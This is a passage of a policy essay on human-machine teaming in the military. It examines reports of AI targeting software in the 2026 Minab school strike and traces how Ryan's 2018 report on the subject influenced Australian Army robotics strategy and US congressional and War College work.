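On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards base.

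The US military was planning its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System software. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to do it. Within Maven, Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents.

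Minab was a case of human-AI teaming at about the speed Ryan foresaw, though it was not a ground-force case and nobody has reported that a machine fired on its own. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds. AI also protected American aircrews, who received threat warnings in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

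The cause of the strike is in dispute. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts. They say the compound was probably on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts missed public information about the school as well as new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

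According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but no one saw the note because the military's systems were not connected.

Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software. According to the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven. The article's headline goes further than those findings by naming Palantir's AI as the cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

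These accounts may be compatible. Maven could have recommended a site because it was marked as a naval facility on an old list, and reviewers could have accepted the recommendation because it matched that list. In that case, people made the original mistake, and the software passed it on quickly and made it seem authoritative.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amnesty International USA criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for saying that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets. Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision. A UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

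The US military has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, Airwars reports. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school's site. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

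So a human probably did make the decision, as Ryan's principle requires, but nine months later no named person had publicly answered for it. Matthias's gap does not explain this, because none of these accounts describes a learning machine that rewrote its own rules and surprised its operators. The military can find out who approved the target and publish the answer, so the missing responsibility is a human choice, much as Johnson argued.

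Ryan's demand for political control is also being poorly met. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to ask how much the military had used AI in its Iran strikes. Elected representatives can't judge whether a system meets Ryan's standard of "legal, ethical, and effective" unless the armed forces tell them how it has performed.

Speed may have mattered less than it seems for targets listed before the war. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, and the United States has thousands of people working on targets, so it could have made time to check them. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time to review targets that appear during the fighting is "exceedingly small".

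Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, an army can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compares old and new satellite images might well have caught the new walls at Minab. But Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad conditions. The software has probably improved since then. Unless it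 has improved a great deal, analysts should use it to flag targets for another look and never as a substitute for checking targets themselves.

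## What influence did the report have on the Australian and US armies?

Ryan's report had its clearest effect on the Australian Army, which quoted it six times in its first robotics strategy later in 2018. In the United States, congressional researchers used it heavily that November. Nobody is known to have credited a US Army decision to the report.

A citation proves that somebody read the report and chose to repeat part of it, but that reader might have made the same decisions without it. Similar ideas are weaker evidence of influence, because several armies were working on the same problem and their writers quoted the same few analysts. Events that fit Ryan's forecasts are not evidence of influence. Ukraine built thousands of ground robots because it was under attack and short of soldiers, and would presumably have done so without the report.

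### What the two armies were already doing

The US military was planning for human-machine teams before Ryan's report. In October 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a concept in which American forces would use teams of people and robots by 2035, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide for Congress, *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The US Army published its own strategy, with five objectives, in March 2017, according to the U.S. Army's *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*. Dvorak's (2017) army briefing slides, *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy*, list the objectives for the next 25 years: increase situational awareness, lighten soldiers' physical and cognitive workloads, sustain the force, facilitate movement and manoeuvre, and protect the force.

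The Australians had started too. Defense.info's *The Australian Army Pursues Un-crewed Armored Vehicles* (2020) traces their strategy to the army's 2017 Innovation Day, an event for finding new equipment. Lieutenant Colonel Robin Smith, a staff officer in the army's Future Land Warfare Branch, led the work. In *An Interview with Robin Smith*, Cox (2020) asked him about the army's four robotics activities in 2019. One used an unmanned ground vehicle that the army had picked through its 2016 Innovation Day and put under contract in 2017.

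So Ryan's report can't be the reason that either army began this work. It could still have shaped what the Australians wrote. The citations may understate his influence, because as a general in the same army he could also have spoken to them directly, but nobody involved in the strategy is known to have described such a conversation.

### Six quotations in the Australian strategy

The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy* is dated October 2018 on its cover and December 2018 in its foreword, six to eight months after Ryan's report. Six of its 17 footnotes cite Ryan, more than any other source. Paul Scharre and a British concept note on human-machine teaming are cited in three each.

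| What Ryan wrote, in paraphrase | How the army used it |
|---|---|
| Human-machine teaming may transform how ground forces plan, train and fight | Opens the introduction |
| The world seems to be in a fourth industrial revolution | Supports a claim that cheap technology is narrowing the gap between armies and small armed groups |
| How a force fights matters at least as much as its new technology | Supports a call for experiments and prototypes |
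| People are becoming the slowest part of decision-making | Opens the section on decisions |
| Human-robot teams offer a way to build mass | Opens the section on mass |
| Each country might be more secure if it developed key technologies itself | Opens the section on industry and universities |

Four of the six quotations open a section, where a writer can add a quotation without changing the argument that follows.

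The plan itself may owe more to the Americans. In the foreword, Lieutenant General Rick Burr, then the chief of army, wrote that robots would increase situational awareness, reduce soldiers' physical and cognitive workloads, improve sustainment, facilitate movement and manoeuvre, extend reach and range, and protect the force. Apart from "reach and range", this is the list in the US Army's 2017 strategy, in the same order. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but none of the 17 footnotes cites that strategy.

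Ryan's influence is most plausible on the subject of mass. Mass is not among the American objectives, and the argument under his quotation is his own argument that machines can make up for a shortage of soldiers. But an army of Australia's size could easily have reached this conclusion without him. Neads and colleagues note that Major General Kathryn Toohey also wrote in 2018 that the chance of greater mass was "very appealing" to a modestly sized force. The British hoped for greater mass too.

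The army made less use of Ryan's warnings. He feared that a soldier in charge of several robots would have more to think about, while the army mainly described cognitive load as something machines would reduce. It conceded in a footnote that more machines would, at least initially, need more maintenance, bandwidth and command arrangements. It also noted the worry that robots might make countries more willing to go to war, but said the strategy "does not seek to address these issues". That is defensible, since an army doesn't decide when its country fights. The army also didn't adopt a figure for robots per soldier, the most specific part of Ryan's forecast.

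The army's case for national industry went beyond the quotation. The Australian government remains responsible for what its robots do, so the army has to understand their algorithms. The army thought this might require Australian AI instead of a foreign "black box", and it cited a British warning that buying components from foreign suppliers would become "increasingly risky".

### The second version, in 2022

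The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022) kept all six quotations, though the number of notes rose from 17 to 41. One of the new sources was a 2021 paper by Wyatt and Jai Galliott, the analyst who had rejected talk of an inevitable robot arms race, so the army was evidently also reading people who disagreed with Ryan.

Most of the changes in the second version came from sources other than Ryan's report. The army took its scale of autonomy from *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020), which was written for the whole Australian Defence Force. At the first of the scale's four levels, a person fully controls a remotely operated machine. At the second, a person monitors an automatic machine and can intervene. At the third, a person supervises an "autonomic" machine while it works out how to do each task. At the highest, a person gives an autonomous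 machine a goal and relies on it to plan the tasks.

The Australian Army also set out three ways of bringing robots into service. It could enhance a vehicle it already owned, for instance by fitting remote control, augment the vehicle with something new, such as software that tracks targets, or replace it with one designed to have no crew, which needs no armour or seats for people. The army stressed that replacement was not the final goal and that the first two would often work better. It was more cautious than Ryan had been in 2018, when he expected much smaller units.

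The Australian government's 2020 Force Structure Plan set aside A$7 billion to A$11 billion for brigades with uncrewed platforms within the next decade. In 2021 the government made robotics and AI a priority for Australia's defence industry, much as Ryan had recommended. The army cited both decisions in its strategy but did not attribute either to him.

The army's LAND 135 project also resembles the period of experiments that Ryan proposed. Through it, the army buys small numbers of robots to learn what they are good for, and passes the lessons to the teams that buy equipment for regular use. But the army had already called for experiments and prototypes in 2018, and it is normal to test an expensive machine before ordering hundreds.

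### What Australian officers thought

The army also paid for research on whether its officers would accept human-machine teaming. Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 officers, ranging from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. Their study cites Ryan's report at least four times, mainly on mass and on machines becoming members of a team. They also interviewed Ryan in September 2020, and he told them that teaming "isn't about replacing people, it's about helping them to be more creative". He was therefore playing down replacement well before the drone war in Ukraine, which gave him new reasons to do so.

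The officers generally disliked giving core military functions to fully autonomous machines. They preferred to speak of "optimisation" rather than "replacement", and some doubted that teaming would keep working in combat. They also worried that designers would automate whatever they could and leave soldiers to do the rest. British planners had warned that this approach tends to produce cheap but less resilient systems.

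Much of the reluctance concerns what it means to be an Australian soldier. The army prizes close combat on foot, and one of its campaigns described every soldier as "an expert in close combat". Officers spoke of a "light infantry mindset" and thought soldiers would be slow to swap their rifles for an autonomous system. One said the army sees technology as "something you've got to carry on your back". Another said the main danger was AI taking people away from "interesting tasks", by which he meant combat. The army would therefore meet the most resistance to using robots in combat, where they could save the most lives.

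Officers also had their own status to consider. Some felt the army already undervalued higher command, and a commander who directs machines from far away is even further from the fighting. Some people outside army headquarters suspected that the real purpose was to save on personnel. Senior officers told the researchers that soldiers' jobs would change but not decrease in number.

Neads and colleagues still concluded that Australian officers can and will adapt, because they care about winning as much as about tradition. A cavalry officer said he was "not excited about technology itself" but about what it could do. An outside expert on the army expected soldiers to embrace any technology that made their jobs easier.

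The interviews are good evidence of how a range of officers talked in 2020, but weaker evidence about the soldiers who would have to work with the robots. The researchers chose the officers for the posts they held, to get a spread of views. None ranked below major, so an officer's prediction that privates won't give up their rifles is only a guess. The interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed some minds.

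### A company with a battlegroup's power

Australia's closest parallel to Ryan's 2030 battlegroup is the Semi-Autonomous Combat Team, a concept that Matthew Sawers and Kim Tang wrote for the government's Defence Science and Technology Group in 2020. As Neads and colleagues describe it, a light infantry company of about 100 soldiers would use robots to match the combat power of a present-day battlegroup. A modern infantry battalion has about 500 people, and a battlegroup adds units from other arms, so each soldier would have to produce the effect of more than five. The concept is also for 2030 but is bolder than Ryan's forecast, which allowed more than twice as many soldiers.

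Neads and colleagues outline two ways an army might team soldiers with robots. In the first, robots would form swarms that coordinate themselves. The swarms would need few radio messages from soldiers, which would help the soldiers stay hidden, but many of the officers doubted that the necessary degree of autonomy was achievable. In the second, crewed vehicles would each direct a group of robots. Less capable robots could manage that, but the force would be less flexible and its radio signals would be easier to detect.

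Either way, soldiers would mostly direct the machines that did the fighting. In the Semi-Autonomous Combat Team, however, infantry still fight at close quarters beside their robots, in units organised much like today's. This fits the officers' preferences but leaves smaller units more vulnerable to casualties. Losing 20 soldiers, killed or wounded, would cut a battalion of 500 by 4% but a company of 100 by 20%. The robots would have to take most of the losses for the smaller unit to last as long in battle.

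The army's trials were more modest. It converted M113s, which are old armoured personnel carriers, to drive without a crew. This freed two seats, so each vehicle could carry eight infantry into an attack instead of six. The army described this as "25% more combat power on the objective", though it is an increase of a third. Smith said that he wanted the demonstration to get people thinking beyond the equipment they worked with, and that it wasn't really about the M113.

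Neither the company concept nor the M113 trial has a known link to Ryan's report. Neads and colleagues discuss the report and both projects but do not trace either project to Ryan.

### Ryan's report in Congress

Some of Ryan's ideas reached American lawmakers within seven months. On 20 November 2018, the Congressional Research Service updated its guide to military robots and AI. The section on what these technologies might mean for US ground forces was based on pages 11 to 14 of Ryan's report, and at least nine of the guide's footnotes cite him. The main text refers only to "one report" or "one study", so readers who skipped the notes would not have known that the ideas came from an Australian general.

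The service quoted Ryan's 2030 battlegroup as an example of how armies might redesign their units. It also repeated the idea of saturating an area with small autonomous systems, and his warning that some major platforms might become obsolete or highly vulnerable. The US Army wanted to replace its Bradley infantry vehicle with one that could also be driven by remote control, and the service added its own warning that infantry riding inside could be stranded under fire if the link failed.

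The service also quoted Ryan's prediction that robots would displace many junior soldiers and upset the usual career pyramid. US Army staff disagreed, telling the researchers in October 2018 that this was a "hypothesis" and that many of those soldiers would move into new jobs supporting the machines. This is the closest thing on record to a US Army response to the report, though the staff may not have known the prediction was Ryan's. Their point was reasonable, since several thousand robots would need many mechanics. The service also cited a 2011 Armed Forces Journal article on why unmanned systems don't reduce the need for people.

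The guide ends with questions that Congress might ask. Several are close to Ryan's concerns, such as which military jobs would shrink and whether robotics specialists should command units or follow a separate technical career. The Congressional Research Service did not credit these questions to him. It advises Congress, which votes on the army's budget, but has no say in how the army organises itself, so its heavy use of Ryan's report is not evidence that the army followed it.

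### The War College and the new platoons

In 2023 a group of master's students at the US Army War College studied human-machine teaming for General James Rainey, the head of Army Futures Command. In *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*, Adams, Shuford and colleagues (2023) tried to work out which uses of teaming would be feasible, militarily useful and ethically acceptable by 2040. They said that they were not experts on the subject.

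The students quoted Ryan, but on the war in Ukraine. He had said that autonomous systems proved their worth there and would spread after the war. A more suggestive sign of his influence is that they divided the field into his three forms of teaming, in his order, in a passage that does not name him. They had read at least some of his work, so they may well have taken the division from him. But they built most of their forecast on four scales of their own, which measured how sociable, autonomous, versatile and robotic a system is. For example, they expected supply work to become much more robotic and autonomous by 2040, and saw it as one of the most likely areas for quick results.

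The US Army's human-machine integration programme, which combines soldiers and robots in the same platoon, is the closest American counterpart to the units Ryan imagined. The army planned its first such platoons for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Its trials have been far smaller than Ryan's battlegroup.

No known citation or statement by a participant connects this programme with Ryan's report. The US Army had wanted robots to carry loads, deliver supplies and protect soldiers since at least March 2017, so it had reasons of its own to build such platoons.
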